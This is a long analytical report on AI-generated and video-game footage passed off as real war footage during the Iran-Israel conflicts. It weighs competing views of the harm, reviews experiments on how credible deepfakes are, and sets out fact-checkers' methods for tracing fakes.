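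*Generative Propaganda* (2025) argues that Kapoor, Narayanan, Simon and their colleagues give too much weight to the technology's quality, cost and distribution in explaining why deceptive AI fakes were rare in the 2024 elections. It finds that social context largely determines whether content resonates and reaches an audience. It also argues that influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, because deception carried legal and reputational risks. If those risks kept deceptive fakes rare in 2024, they may not do so in a war, because an anonymous account posting footage has much less to lose than a political consultant.

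### A break: any place, within minutes

The argument that AI-generated war video will break from the pattern of the game clips starts with the tools. BBC Verify quoted Timothy Graham on the collapsed barrier to faking war footage. In the same report, Henry Ajder, an expert on generative AI, said the tools had never been "so available, so easy and so cheap to use". Victoire Rio, who runs the technology policy group What To Fix, was more concerned with distribution, and said the route onto social media "can now be almost fully automated".

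Automation changes a faker's work more than cheaper production alone does. To pass off a game clip, someone had to find a suitable video, cut out the parts that showed it was from a game and write a caption. Software can now write the prompt, generate the clip, caption it and post it, then do the same for the next explosion in the news, without relying on footage that Arma players have already uploaded.

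X also pays creators for views if they have a premium subscription and five million unpaid views within three months. Graham estimated the rate at about $8 to $12 per million views by verified users, so ten million such views would earn $80 to $120. That is little for an evening spent staging a battle in Arma 3, but it is more worthwhile when each video takes a few minutes and an account can post dozens. Graham called viral AI content "a money printer" for people in the programme. X's head of product said that 99% of the accounts spreading AI war videos were trying to exploit these payments.

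Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking organisation based in Canada, reached a similar conclusion from experience. It has covered elections, protests and crackdowns in Iran since 2017, and it wrote the account of the June 2025 war that EDMO published. In earlier crises it mostly dealt with old videos and miscaptioned pictures, "tactics we've grown used to spotting". When explosions hit Tehran on 13 June 2025, its staff expected the same. They found no recycled images, because residents were posting so much genuine footage. The AI fakes arrived only after Iran struck back. Factnameh called the June strikes a turning point, citing the volume and sophistication of the fakes and how easily anyone could use the tools.

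In *Fake explosions, fake missiles, fake troops* (2026), CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale also compared the AI-generated scenes from Iran with the crude fakes that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

These observers expect AI to change what people believe as well as what they see. Their argument is strongest where a fake needs to show a particular place. BBC Verify found that one such fake, a video of the Burj Khalifa on fire, had tens of millions of views.

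The case for a break depends on such detail making a difference. Simon, Altay and Mercier hold that the particular content of a false story matters less than the broad narrative it supports. On their view, a viewer who wants to see Israel hit will accept any dark skyline with an explosion. But if detail does make a difference, a recognisable skyline will convince people who would have scrolled past a generic one, and may worry people who have no side in the war.

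A second prediction is that when the person who generates a video also posts it as real, fact-checkers will have no older upload to find. Graham, Ajder and Rio did not discuss this with BBC Verify, but it follows from how the tools work.

This does not apply to every AI fake. In two of Factnameh's own cases, someone had borrowed an AI creation, much as others had borrowed game clips. The *Tehran Times*, an English-language newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted a video of a ruined city as "Doomsday in Tel Aviv". Factnameh traced it to an Arabic TikTok account that regularly makes AI scenes of imaginary destruction. A picture of a bomb crater came from an art account that had posted it before the war. The prediction is therefore that fewer fakers should need to borrow as generating a new scene becomes easier than searching for an old one.

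A break in volume means a sharp rise in false footage, with AI supplying most of the increase. Swasti Chatterjee, a fact-checking editor at the Indian site BOOM, had worked through the Covid pandemic and Operation Sindoor before the Iran war began. Chatterjee told ThePrint that AI-generated visuals "have practically overwhelmed us". Factnameh expects that as fakes multiply, people will begin to doubt real videos too.

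If fewer fakes can be traced to original footage, marks inside the file become more useful. A hidden watermark such as Google's SynthID might be the only direct evidence of which tool made a clip. Factnameh asks technology companies for better detection and clear labels.

The same reasoning supports platform rules that reduce the reward for posting fakes or limit automated accounts. On this view, volunteers will struggle to correct fakes, because a program can produce videos faster than people can check them. Brookings notes that a company can reassign its own staff in a crisis but cannot control how many volunteers turn up, and that volunteers may lack the tools to judge AI content. According to Manara Magazine (2026), Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, has criticised Meta as poorly equipped for the scale and speed of AI misinformation. Graham doubts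 that any platform will fully resolve the conflict between paying for engagement and keeping information accurate.

### Lost trust: real footage suffers most

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" in 2018. They argued that convincing fakes would help dishonest people dismiss real evidence as fake, as well as pass off fakes as real.

Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS, a group that defends video evidence of human rights abuses, has developed the argument in the context of the Iran wars. In *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, Alimardani and Rigot (2026) argue, roughly, that once everyone knows realistic fakes exist, anybody who dislikes a genuine recording can call it AI. The accusation is easy to make and needs no evidence. Investigators may prove it wrong, but by then many people have heard it and moved on. AI-generated lies can therefore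 succeed even when fact-checkers expose them, because "they only have to create an interval of doubt". Their colleague shirin anlen calls the result "ambient uncertainty".

On this view, a fake can do harm without persuading anyone. In April 2026, a pro-Israel commentator posted an AI-generated image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran and said it showed the Iranian government's killing of protesters that January. The killings were real, and Alimardani and Rigot argue that the fake, once exposed, helped the government cast doubt on all evidence of them. The clip that ITV mistook for the IRA's film was also supposed to show a real attack, but nobody is known to have used ITV's mistake to deny the attack.

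An accusation of AI is also harder to test than an accusation of game footage. If someone says a video comes from Arma 3, others can ask for the original upload, but an AI video may have no original to ask for, and the person who filmed a real one has to prove that it is real. In the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes*, Alimardani said that accounts dismissing genuine pictures from the 2026 war relied on "just vibes", with remarks such as "the lighting is too good".

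Alimardani and Rigot agree with Simon and Altay that denial is old, but disagree about who can use it. During the war in Tigray, which began in 2020, Ethiopia's government cut communications, probably to hide atrocities. That required control of the networks, but now anyone with a social media account can cast doubt on a recording, and people on every side of a war do so.

The effect of fake war video depends largely on whether viewers have a source they trust. Simon and Altay expect people who are unsure about a video to turn to an established news organisation. Alimardani and Rigot describe Iranians in June 2025 who distrusted both Israel and, after decades of official lies, their own government. Some assumed that reports of civilian deaths were exaggerated until they saw the results themselves. Others could not tell whether an evacuation warning was genuine. Both accounts can be accurate,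 since the first draws mostly on wealthy democracies and the second on a heavily censored country at war.

This view is less pessimistic about tracing than the case for a break. Sam Dubberley, who leads digital investigations at Human Rights Watch, told the Reuters Institute that fakes had not fundamentally changed how his team works. "It slows us down," he said. His team can quickly recognise obvious fakes but has more material to sort through. Investigators who preserve footage for a possible trial must now show that it is not synthetic, in addition to showing where and when it was filmed. The larger worry is that people may keep arguing about footage even after investigators have correctly established whether it is real. Manara Magazine states that verification "no longer settles disputes over authenticity", and adds that AI checking tools have mistaken fake material for real and real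 material for fake.

This argument depends less on the number of fakes than the case for a break does. Alimardani told the Reuters Institute that "the mere existence of synthetic media" gives people a way to dismiss real evidence. She and Rigot think the flood of fakes in 2026 made the problem worse. But even if a platform removed most of the fakes, people could still dismiss real evidence this way.

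Alimardani and Rigot's proposed remedies therefore start with real recordings. They want phones and cameras to attach provenance data when someone films, editing software to preserve it, and platforms to stop stripping it from uploads. A witness in Iran may face arrest if a file reveals who made it, so they also recommend apps such as ProofMode and Tella, which let people control the identifying data attached to their evidence. They think spotting and labelling fakes one at a time will always lag behind new fakes. They also want platforms to stop assuming that any use of AI makes a picture false, since ordinary photographs now often include AI edits.

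Alimardani does not claim that this system exists yet. She told the Reuters Institute that most phones do not sign what they record and that most platforms do not show users the provenance information they receive. She said provenance "isn't yet a factor" for the Iran war.

If this view is right, the history of game clips is an incomplete guide to the effects of AI-generated war video. Fact-checkers compiled that history by looking for fakes that people believed were real, so it cannot be used to estimate how often people mistook real footage for fake.

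### Where the predictions differ

Some people combine these views. Alexios Mantzarlis, the founding director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told the Reuters Institute that AI content misleads people most when it appears among real posts and they scroll past without looking closely, though many could recognise the fake if they paused. He gives attention as much importance as Simon, Altay and Mercier do, but he also wants platforms to label or remove deceptive AI content.

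All three views allow for a rise in AI fakes, so a rise alone cannot show which is right. They differ over whether AI adds to the total number of fakes or replaces older kinds, and over how the new fakes affect their audience. In the table, "inferred" marks a prediction that follows from a view's reasoning but that the people named above did not make explicitly.

| | Continuity | A break | Lost trust |
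|---|---|---|---|
| **Belief** | Realism adds little; people accept clips that suit their views or come from a trusted source | Realistic clips of named places deceive more people | A fake can do harm even if few people believe it |
| **Tracing** | Existing methods still work | More fakes have no earlier copy to find (inferred) | Experts can still verify footage, but more slowly and without ending the dispute |
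| **Volume** | AI replaces some cruder fakes; the audience for fakes grows little | False footage increases sharply, mostly because of AI | The existence of AI fakes is enough to cause harm; more of them make it worse |
| **Doubt about real footage** | Limited; people rely more on sources they trust | Grows as fakes multiply | The main harm, with every side dismissing real evidence |
| **Provenance** | Helps professionals but changes few minds (inferred) | Watermarks matter more, where generators add them (inferred) | Most useful on real recordings, from the moment of filming |
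| **Platform rules** | Rules aimed only at AI miss much of the problem | Cutting payments and automated posting works better than volunteer corrections (inferred) | Labelling individual fakes is not enough; platforms must preserve the provenance of real footage |

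## Does realism decide whether people believe a clip?

Many of the game clips that people passed off as war look artificial at full quality. In June 2025, AAP FactCheck asked academics who study games and graphics about four Arma 3 clips shared as footage of the Israel-Iran war. The academics pointed to bullets that flew through trees without disturbing them, water that stayed smooth beneath a low-flying jet, and what looked like the same tree repeated across the landscape. Nearby bullets and distant hills were in perfect focus together, which would not happen with a real camera. David Conroy, a computer scientist at the Queensland University of Technology, said the clips did not generally look realistic. One of the clips still drew at least three million views.

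View counts are weak evidence of belief, because they include people who scrolled past or laughed. Comments are slightly better evidence. *Video game footage mistaken for Israel-Hamas conflict* (Summers, 2023) describes Arma 3 clips on Facebook. Many of them named the game in the line that shows what a user is doing, but some commenters still prayed for the people they thought they were watching. Several of the videos had a caption about an Israeli F-16 shooting down a Hamas Su-57, an advanced Russian fighter, although Hamas has no fighter jets.

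### Blur, shake and darkness

Bohemia's list of warning signs, which PC Gamer reprinted, begins with very low resolution, exaggerated camera shake, darkness and a lack of sound. Each of these hides something that could expose the clip. Low resolution blurs repeated textures and hard edges. Shake makes it hard to follow a bullet into a tree. Darkness hides the landscape, and silence removes sound effects that a player might recognise. The viewer mostly sees bright streaks and the outline of an aircraft, which a game can draw well.

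A degraded game clip looks much like what people expect from a war, because genuine war footage often looks poor. The Decoder, a news site about AI, describes such footage as typically shot from a distance and at night. A poor picture could still make people suspicious. Full Fact's *Video of helicopter crashing ‘in Ukraine’ is actually from a video game* points out that most phones now have good cameras, so very blurry footage has become less common, even at night.

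Realism matters up to a point. Fakers who blur a clip presumably think viewers would notice the flaws in a sharp copy. A blurred clip only has to look like a bad phone video, and Arma has been able to produce footage that realistic for years. Blur helps AI-generated video in the same way. Full Fact examined a compilation of supposed Israeli strikes on Iranian bases in which three of the four clips were probably AI-generated, and many of the copies online were grainy and blurry. None of the experiments described below showed some people a sharp Arma clip and others a degraded copy, so they can't measure how much the blur helps.

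### Events that few people have seen

Most people know from experience how a face moves or how water pours, but very few have watched an air-defence gun fire at a jet. A viewer without specialist knowledge therefore has little reason to doubt a clip of one. AAP's experts relied partly on such knowledge. Conroy said that an F-35 can strike from far outside the range of most anti-aircraft weapons, so it would have no reason to fly low in front of one. The gun in one clip looked like a type usually mounted on ships. In another clip, Michael Hitchens of Macquarie University recognised what seemed to be a Soviet-era missile vehicle that Iran is not known to own.

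Some viewers notice that a clip looks odd but still believe it, like the X user who admired the jets in the February 2026 Arma clip for not looking real. People who have never seen an air raid may expect one to look unreal.

### "Live" and "breaking"

When a clip is labelled breaking news, people can excuse whatever seems wrong with it by assuming that the camera operator was in a hurry or that other news outlets haven't caught up yet. The Facebook streams of February 2022 used breaking-news banners for hours. In June 2025, one of the Arma clips that AAP checked began with "BREAKING: Terror in the skies over Israel", and the *Tehran Times* put "#Breaking" on its AI-generated video of a ruined Tel Aviv. The technique therefore works with both game footage and AI-generated video.

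The only evidence that labels make people believe a clip is that fakers keep using them. The fakers may be copying each other, and the clips might have done as well without the labels. The most-viewed helicopter post of October 2023 had a boast but no banner.

### Trust in whoever shared it

Simon and Altay argue that a clip's source matters more than its picture. The broadcasts on ITV and Republic TV fit that argument, and so does Ben Mulroney's 2026 post. His television job gave the Arma jets a credibility that, PC Gamer argued, ordinary influencers lack.

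Trust explains how a clip spreads better than it explains how it starts, since the first person to post it is often a stranger to viewers. Repetition may help at that stage. *TAU study highlights risks of using AI in visual media*, from American Friends of Tel Aviv University, describes an experiment in which people looked at a mix of real photographs and AI-generated images, then saw them again among new ones. The familiar images seemed more real to them. If the same is true of video, a clip gains credibility each time it appears in someone's feed, whoever posts it.

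### Wanting or expecting it to be true

The captions on game clips nearly always announce an enemy loss, which gives one side a reason to believe them. In June 2025, people used both game footage and AI-generated images to support the claim that Iran had shot down Israeli F-35s. AAP found Arma clips with captions making this claim. Factnameh, whose account EDMO published, found AI-generated pictures of the wreckage. One, which state television broadcast, had a misplaced Star of David and undisturbed grass around the crash site. Another showed a jet of absurd proportions half-buried in sand beside a crowd.

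Officials and state media repeated the story for weeks, until state television withdrew it on 10 July and blamed a "Zionist psychological operation". Neither kind of fake was well made. Belief in the story seems to have led people to accept the pictures more than the reverse. But viewers who trusted state television had another reason to believe the story, so this case doesn't show whether people believed it out of trust or wishful thinking.

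Experiments have produced mixed results on how much people's wishes affect what they believe. Christopher Lucas, who helped run a large American study of political deepfakes, found that people were more likely to doubt a scandal if it hurt their own party. But Austrian participants with stronger anti-immigration views found fake posts about refugees no more credible than other participants did.

People can believe a clip because they expect such footage to exist, even if they don't want it to be true. ITV's director already knew of the IRA's real film of the attack and wanted a longer copy when he came across the Arma 2 clip. Someone who had never heard of the attack might have been harder to fool.

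### A shortage of real footage

People may also accept a fake because they cannot find anything better. Factnameh said recycled images were absent on 13 June 2025 because so much video filmed by Tehran residents was online that there was "no vacuum to fill".

That fits the shortage explanation. But a general lack of footage from the war cannot explain the AI fakes that appeared within a day of Iran's retaliation, because a lot of genuine video had just come out of Tehran.

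The new fakes mostly showed Israeli losses. Factnameh lists a ruined Tel Aviv, craters in Israeli cities and lost F-35s, and Al-Monitor's *Tech-fueled misinformation distorts Iran-Israel fighting* (2025) adds false scenes of damage at Ben Gurion Airport. Video of Tehran would not have satisfied someone who wanted to see Israeli losses. Genuine video from Israel may have been scarcer than video from Tehran, but Factnameh did not compare the amounts.

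Many of the fakes showed events that had not happened. They included trucks supposedly carrying 750 Pakistani missiles to Iran, Israelis marching for peace with gibberish on their signs, and Iranians cheering "We Love Israel!" Genuine footage could not have met the demand for these scenes, which came mostly from people wanting the war to have gone differently.

Other fact-checkers found a more mixed picture in the first days. A DW check dated 13 June included a TikTok video that supposedly showed Iranian sites destroyed by Israel. Every scene was AI-generated, and the video had over 660,000 views when DW checked it. Within days of the first strikes, Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch*, from a network of European broadcasters, reported both old footage and AI content. Factnameh's observation therefore describes what its own staff saw and may not hold for every country or platform.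 Plentiful video of Tehran's streets may have discouraged fakes of those streets, but ordinary residents could not supply similar footage from inside a nuclear site.

Some fakes would probably have appeared however much real footage was available, because a government that wants to look strong has reason to release them anyway. The conflict researcher Emerson Brooking told Michigan Public (2025) that Iran had been "saturating the space" with AI-generated conflict material since its first exchanges of fire with Israel in 2024.

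### How well people recognise AI-generated video

All of these causes can apply to AI-generated video as well as game footage. AI-generated video could still deceive more people than game footage does if it looks real even when viewers examine it closely.

The largest recent test suggests that people often mistake AI-generated videos for real ones. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, recruited 973 American adults in November 2025 and showed each 18 silent videos of everyday health, environmental and entertainment scenes. Half were real, and half came from the AI generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They judged about 38% of the AI-generated videos to be real.

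Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 36 clips to 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video production. When Veo 3 had made a clip from a text prompt, participants judged it to be real 57% of the time, not far below the 64% for real clips. The figure was only 21% for clips that a different model had animated from a still picture. The Veo result comes from six clips, and designers had picked the best of several attempts, as a careful faker might.

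Participants' accuracy also depended on what a clip showed. They accepted real nature scenes as real only about 48% of the time, and did better with film and historical scenes. That supports the idea that people judge a video partly by whether it looks the way they expect such a scene to look.

A British experiment tested realism more directly, though with still images. Farooq and de Vreese (2025), in *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI*, assigned 292 people to see images with high or low realism and high or low emotional content. They based the set on images that had circulated as disinformation. People were more likely to accept realistic AI images as authentic, but were less confident about those judgements. Emotional content made no significant difference.

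So realism helps a fake pass when people examine a picture and ask whether AI made it. These studies don't show how much of an advantage it gives AI over Arma, because none of them included game footage. The researchers also told participants to look for fakes. Someone scrolling through news of an air raid may never ask whether a clip is real, in which case a crude fake can fool them as easily as a good one.

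### Whether more advanced fakes are more convincing

Studies have compared AI fakes of politicians with simpler fakes. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) describes a 2020 experiment in which a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed. Some groups saw an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, who had run for the Democratic presidential nomination, presented as a deepfake video, an audio recording, text or an acted impersonation. Others saw an ordinary attack advertisement or nothing false. The video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* (2024). The differences were not statistically significant.

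In the Austrian refugee experiment, reported in *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) showed each of 802 people one of four Facebook posts about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One was a real interview with an accurate caption. The other three claimed that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. The first of these put the false caption on the unedited interview, the second also spliced in words from other interviews, and the third was a deepfake with an impersonator's voice and altered lip movements.

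On a seven-point credibility scale, the accurate post scored 3.78, the false caption 3.36 and the spliced video 3.28. The deepfake scored lowest, 0.39 standard deviations below the false caption and 0.32 below the spliced video, which are small to moderate differences. In *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation*, Hameleers (2024) also found deepfakes less credible than cheap fakes, in two experiments with similar anti-immigration messages.

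The simplest fakes did best, which supports the continuity view, but the likely reasons for this result limit that support. Viewers may have spotted flaws in the deepfake, and it had von der Leyen say something more blatantly false than the original interview did. Weikmann and colleagues cite other experiments in which people found high-quality deepfakes as credible as real video. If flaws explain the deepfake's poor results, realism matters, and better generators could remove the disadvantage. These findings show that advanced technology is no advantage when the result looks wrong, but they leave open whether a flawless AI video would do better than a false caption.

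### How much the picture adds to the claim

Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues at MIT tested whether people are more likely to believe a claim when they see it on video than when they read it. According to MIT News' *Is watching believing?*, 7,609 Americans watched a video, read a transcript or received no information. One experiment used 48 political advertisements, and the other used 24 popular YouTube clips about Covid-19. People were modestly more likely to believe that something had happened if they saw it on video.

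The effect was clearer in India. Sundar, Molina and Cho (2021), in *Seeing Is Believing*, showed each of 180 people in and around Delhi and Patna one of three false stories that had circulated there, as a WhatsApp message in video, audio or text. None of the videos needed AI. One showed a machine supposedly making rice from plastic, and another used slowed-down sound to make a politician seem drunk. On a seven-point credibility scale, the videos scored 4.58, the audio versions 3.94 and the text 3.87.

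Video was more convincing mainly to people who did not care much about the subject. Those who cared a lot found text and audio more convincing. Over 70% of participants in every group explained their judgement by referring to things they had heard or experienced before. Only 26% of those who watched a video mentioned how real it seemed.

The results may differ from those of the Warren experiment because the audiences differed. Americans already had opinions about Warren, while some of the people who saw the Indian stories had little interest in the subject. If that is the reason, war footage should affect distant, casual viewers most. The caption alone might persuade committed supporters of either side.

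### From politicians' faces to explosions

None of these video experiments tested combat footage. Their results apply to it unevenly.

The findings about captions should carry over best. An Arma clip doesn't show where or when it takes place, so the caption has to name the war, just as a caption supplied the false claim about von der Leyen. The poor results for deepfakes are a worse guide. Viewers have watched faces all their lives and know how a familiar politician talks, which helps them notice a mismatched mouth, but they have no such experience of missile strikes.

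War also makes extreme scenes believable in a way that ordinary politics does not. Barari and colleagues asked people to pick out the fakes in a feed of eight news videos. Only 21% recognised a deepfake of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about taxes, while 89% recognised one of Donald Trump announcing his resignation. People could reject the Trump video because it was so unlikely. But when missiles are landing on a city, a video of a burning building there is plausible.

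Xue and colleagues used everyday scenes, so their results don't show whether people would be better or worse at judging war footage. People may do worse with explosions, which are less familiar to most of them than kitchens. But they may do better with collisions and collapsing buildings, where AI models make some of their most obvious mistakes.

### Believing, sharing and changing one's mind

Someone can share a fake without believing it is real. In March 2026, an X user posted an AI-generated video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv. According to The JC (2026), it drew four million views and 35,000 likes, although solar panels on the buildings were visibly distorted. The user later acknowledged that the video appeared to be AI-generated, but defended posting it as a reflection of what Gaza had suffered.

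Belief still seems to encourage sharing. In the study by Xue and colleagues, overconfidence in judging a video went with more willingness to share it with friends or family when participants thought it was real, and less when they thought it was AI-generated. Across all the videos, an increase of one standard deviation in overconfidence went with a rise of 0.33 points in willingness to share on a seven-point scale, where the average was low, at 2.44. These are correlations, so overconfidence may not be the cause.

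Whether people believe a video doesn't reliably predict whether it changes their minds. In Wittenberg's experiments, video's advantage over text was only a third as large for attitudes and behaviour as for belief. A fake can also affect people who doubt it. Weikmann and colleagues asked participants whether von der Leyen favoured giving preference to Christian refugees. Those who had seen the deepfake agreed more strongly that she did than those who had seen the real interview, by 0.30 standard deviations, even though they rated the deepfake as less credible. The spliced video had a slightly larger effect, at 0.44. Neither changed agreement with three broader false statements about the EU and refugees. Only the deepfake significantly worsened opinions of von der Leyen.

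Such effects may not last. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in which deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised the videos were fake, but the negative feelings had largely faded within a week. None of these studies measured whether a fake battle changes anyone's opinion of a war, and the millions of views for game clips don't measure that either.

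### What should carry over to AI-generated video

Nobody has shown people the same war claim with an Arma clip, an AI-generated video and no picture. The closest comparisons are between video and text. In the Warren experiment, text alone deceived as many people as the deepfake. In India, 58% of those who watched a false story said it was real, compared with 33% of those who read it. On these figures, the words alone could account for between just over half and all of the belief in a fake video. The Indian estimate is particularly uncertain because only about 60 people saw each format.

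If war clips are similar, most of the belief in them came from the caption, the person who shared the clip, and what viewers already expected or wanted to be true, and owed little or nothing to realism. Those causes do not depend on whether a game or an AI model made the footage, so they should work just as well for AI-generated clips.

The rest did depend on the picture, but the picture only had to resemble bad phone footage of distant aircraft at night. Arma could already produce that, so AI can add little when the scene and caption are the same. AI has a clearer advantage with daylight streets, crowds and recognisable landmarks, which are much harder to fake with a game. AI should therefore increase the number of events that people can fake convincingly more than the share of people who believe any one claim.

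## Can fact-checkers still trace a fake to its source?

Fact-checkers usually exposed game clips by finding the original video, with the game's name still attached. An AI-generated clip may have no original to find, but fact-checkers can still compare it with what they know about the place, the weapons and the event. Those checks don't depend on how someone made the fake.

### The procedure for a game clip

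Fact-checkers draw on eight steps. They rarely need all of them, and the order varies.

1. **Find the earliest copy.** A video that was online before an event cannot show that event.
2. **Run a reverse image search on several frames.** Tools such as Google Lens and TinEye look for earlier appearances of a still. One frame may be too dark or blurred to match, and a compilation may have several sources.
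3. **Search video sites for the caption and the game's title.** This sometimes finds an original that an image search missed.
4. **Read the uploader's description.** Many gaming channels name the game there.
5. **Check the developer's list of visual clues.** Bohemia Interactive published one for Arma 3.
6. **Identify the weapons.** The question is whether either side in the war owns them.
7. **Geolocate the scene.** Buildings, roads and hills should match maps and satellite images of the place in the caption.
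8. **Look for independent reports.** If a major attack took place, other witnesses and news outlets should have noticed it.

Several organisations used these steps on the same video in October 2023. It shows a man in military uniform firing missiles at a helicopter until it crashes. Facebook pages in the Philippines posted the video on 8 October, claimed it showed fighting between Israel and Hamas, and added casualty figures they credited to Al Jazeera. One page's copy had 413,000 views when VERA Files published *Video game footage FALSELY claimed as scene from Israel-Hamas conflict* (2023).

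Newschecker, an Indian fact-checking site, first searched the news for "Hamas helicopter strike Israel" and found no credible reports. It then ran a reverse image search on frames from the video and found two uploads by gaming channels, one from March 2022 that only showed similar gameplay and the original from 27 February 2023. The original's title included "ARMA3", and in the description, quoted by VERA Files, the uploader called the video "just a military simulation". Full Fact noted in *Video game footage used to falsely claim clip of missile hitting helicopter* that the YouTube copy was also higher quality.

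The video was uploaded more than seven months before the war began, which was enough to disprove the caption. Fact-checkers could then tell from the description what the video was.

Another video supposedly showed Hamas shooting down four Israeli helicopters. Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani site, searched YouTube for "Arma 3 – 4 helicopters shot down" and found the same clip, uploaded three days before Hamas attacked. Someone had to guess the game before making that search, but a surviving watermark can make guessing unnecessary. In *False war imagery flooded social media after US attack on Iran*, Tuquero (2025) followed the watermark on a video of a supposed B-2 bomber to a TikTok account that had posted it a month earlier with the hashtag "#microsoftflightsimulator".

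The weapons in a clip can show that it is fake even when nobody has found the original. Snopes checked a similar helicopter video whose captions asked X users to like it for Israel or repost it for Palestine. One user replied that it was Arma 3 and that, even if it weren't, "thats a russian helicopter". According to the original video's title, it was a Ka-52, a Russian attack helicopter that Israel does not fly.

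Geolocation is less useful for game clips because the countryside in a game may not match anywhere on Earth, and failing to find a place doesn't prove that it is imaginary.

### "Doomsday in Tel Aviv"

The first four steps can all work on an AI-generated video that someone has copied from another account. In June 2025, the *Tehran Times* copied one showing a bird's-eye view of a ruined city and posted it on X as "Doomsday in Tel Aviv".

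Full Fact looked for earlier copies and found the video on TikTok and Instagram accounts with the same branding. These accounts were apparently the first to post it, on 28 May. Israel did not attack Iran until 13 June, so the video could not show damage from Iran's retaliation. As with the helicopter clip, the date was enough to disprove the claim before anyone had established how the video was made.

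Most of the other evidence came from the Instagram page that posted the video. The page had shared many similar videos of destroyed buildings, along with others that were clearly not real, and its profile mentioned artificial intelligence. Full Fact also found visual errors. Two cars approaching each other at a junction merged into one, and Siwei Lyu, an expert in digital media forensics, pointed to windows with inconsistent shapes and positions. Full Fact concluded that the video was "almost certainly" AI-generated.

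Some copies were so grainy that these errors were hard to see. Full Fact therefore advised readers to search for a clearer version, which also works for Arma clips. Factnameh also traced the video to TikTok. According to its analysis, published by EDMO, the *Tehran Times* left its post up after Factnameh had debunked it.

Fact-checkers traced several other AI-generated clips from that war in the same way. On 22 June, an X account posted a video of lightning striking a cloud of smoke and said the lightning proved the explosion was nuclear. Tuquero found it on YouTube, where someone had posted it four days earlier with the caption "ai video". Eurovision News Spotlight's *On the digital frontlines of the Iran-Israel war* describes how Radio Canada's journalists traced a cropped, low-resolution video of missiles hitting a building in Tel Aviv by finding other copies that still had the logo of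 Google's Veo video generator.

People also recycle AI fakes, which gives later fact-checkers an earlier copy to find, even if there was none when the fake was first posted. On 9 August 2026, an X account called Iran Mil Updates posted a video of Iran supposedly bombing Israel's Ben Gurion Airport. Annie Lab's *Dated AI video used to falsely claim Iran struck Israeli airport* (2026) found that it was an old AI-generated clip.

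### When there is no earlier copy

The first four steps fail if someone generates a clip for a particular event and immediately posts it as real. The earliest copy already has the false caption, and a reverse image search finds only reposts. Fact-checkers have no game title to use in a keyword search, and nobody has written an honest description of the clip.

If a search finds no earlier copy of a clip, the clip is probably not recycled, though the search engine may have missed an earlier version. The result doesn't help a fact-checker tell real footage from AI-generated footage, because a newly generated video of a missile strike has no earlier copy, and neither does one that an eyewitness filmed a minute before posting it.

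In June 2025, Full Fact had trouble tracing a picture that supposedly showed Tel Aviv. It had not seen anyone share the picture before the posts it was checking, credit it to a different source or publish it in a credible news outlet. This lack of evidence makes a weaker case against the picture than an upload dated before the war would.

Fact-checkers can disprove a fake without knowing where it came from. On 1 March 2026, a video appeared on X with the claim that Iran had sunk the American aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln. Tuquero (2026), in *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation*, compared it with Associated Press photographs of the carrier from 2019 and January 2026. The lines on the deck did not match, and there were no credible reports of the ship sinking. These findings were enough to reject the video, but they didn't show who made it or what tool they used.

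A search sometimes finds material used to make a fake. BBC Verify found that the fake satellite image of the American naval base in Bahrain, which the *Tehran Times* had shared, appeared to be based on a publicly available picture from February 2025. Three vehicles were parked in the same spots in both pictures, which were supposedly taken a year apart. Video generators can also start from a real photograph, and if that photograph is online, a reverse image search may find it.

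These cases support both the continuity view, that existing methods will work, and the prediction that more fakes will have no earlier copy. They don't show how common each kind of fake is. Fact-checkers are more likely to publish a check they can settle, so clips with a findable original are probably overrepresented.

### Visual clues

Bohemia wrote its clues for Arma 3, and some of them work badly on AI-generated video. The first two columns below contain the full list from Thubron's *Arma 3 dev says it is still being used*.

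| Clue | Why it suggests a game | Does it help with AI-generated video? |
|---|---|---|
| Very low resolution | Blur and large pixels hide the game's graphics | A little. Blur hides AI errors too, but reposting also degrades real video |
| Shaky camera | Fakers film a computer screen and exaggerate the shake | Very little. A prompt can ask for a shaky camera |
| Darkness | It hides a lack of detail | Very little. AI can also make detailed daylight scenes |
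| No sound | Players may recognise the game's sound effects | Only in a different form. Some generators add sound, so listen for unintelligible voices or a suspiciously quiet background |
| No people in motion | Games animate people poorly | No. AI-generated crowds are common, so look for people who merge or limbs that vanish |
| Parts of the game's interface | Ammunition counters or messages may remain at the edges | No. A generator's logo is the nearest equivalent, and people can crop it out |
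| Unnatural smoke, fire and dust | Games build them from separate little clouds | Yes. In the March 2026 Tel Aviv clip, Malashenko saw smoke drift away in batches |
| Wrong vehicles, uniforms or equipment | Players may use weapons that neither side owns | Yes, though the error is often a distorted version of the right equipment |

Visual clues also become less useful as generators improve. In March 2026, a journalist at the Belgian broadcaster VRT dismissed a video of a rocket hitting the Burj Khalifa partly because its smoke and debris looked like a cartoon. He judged that "a slightly older AI model" had made it, according to Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*. A newer model might not have made the same mistakes.

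Recent experiments suggest that people can no longer reliably spot AI video by looking closely. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) asked 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists to judge whether 22 clips were real, 12 of which AI had generated or altered. The participants were right 54.7% of the time, about what they would have scored by calling every clip fake. The specialists did no better than the students.

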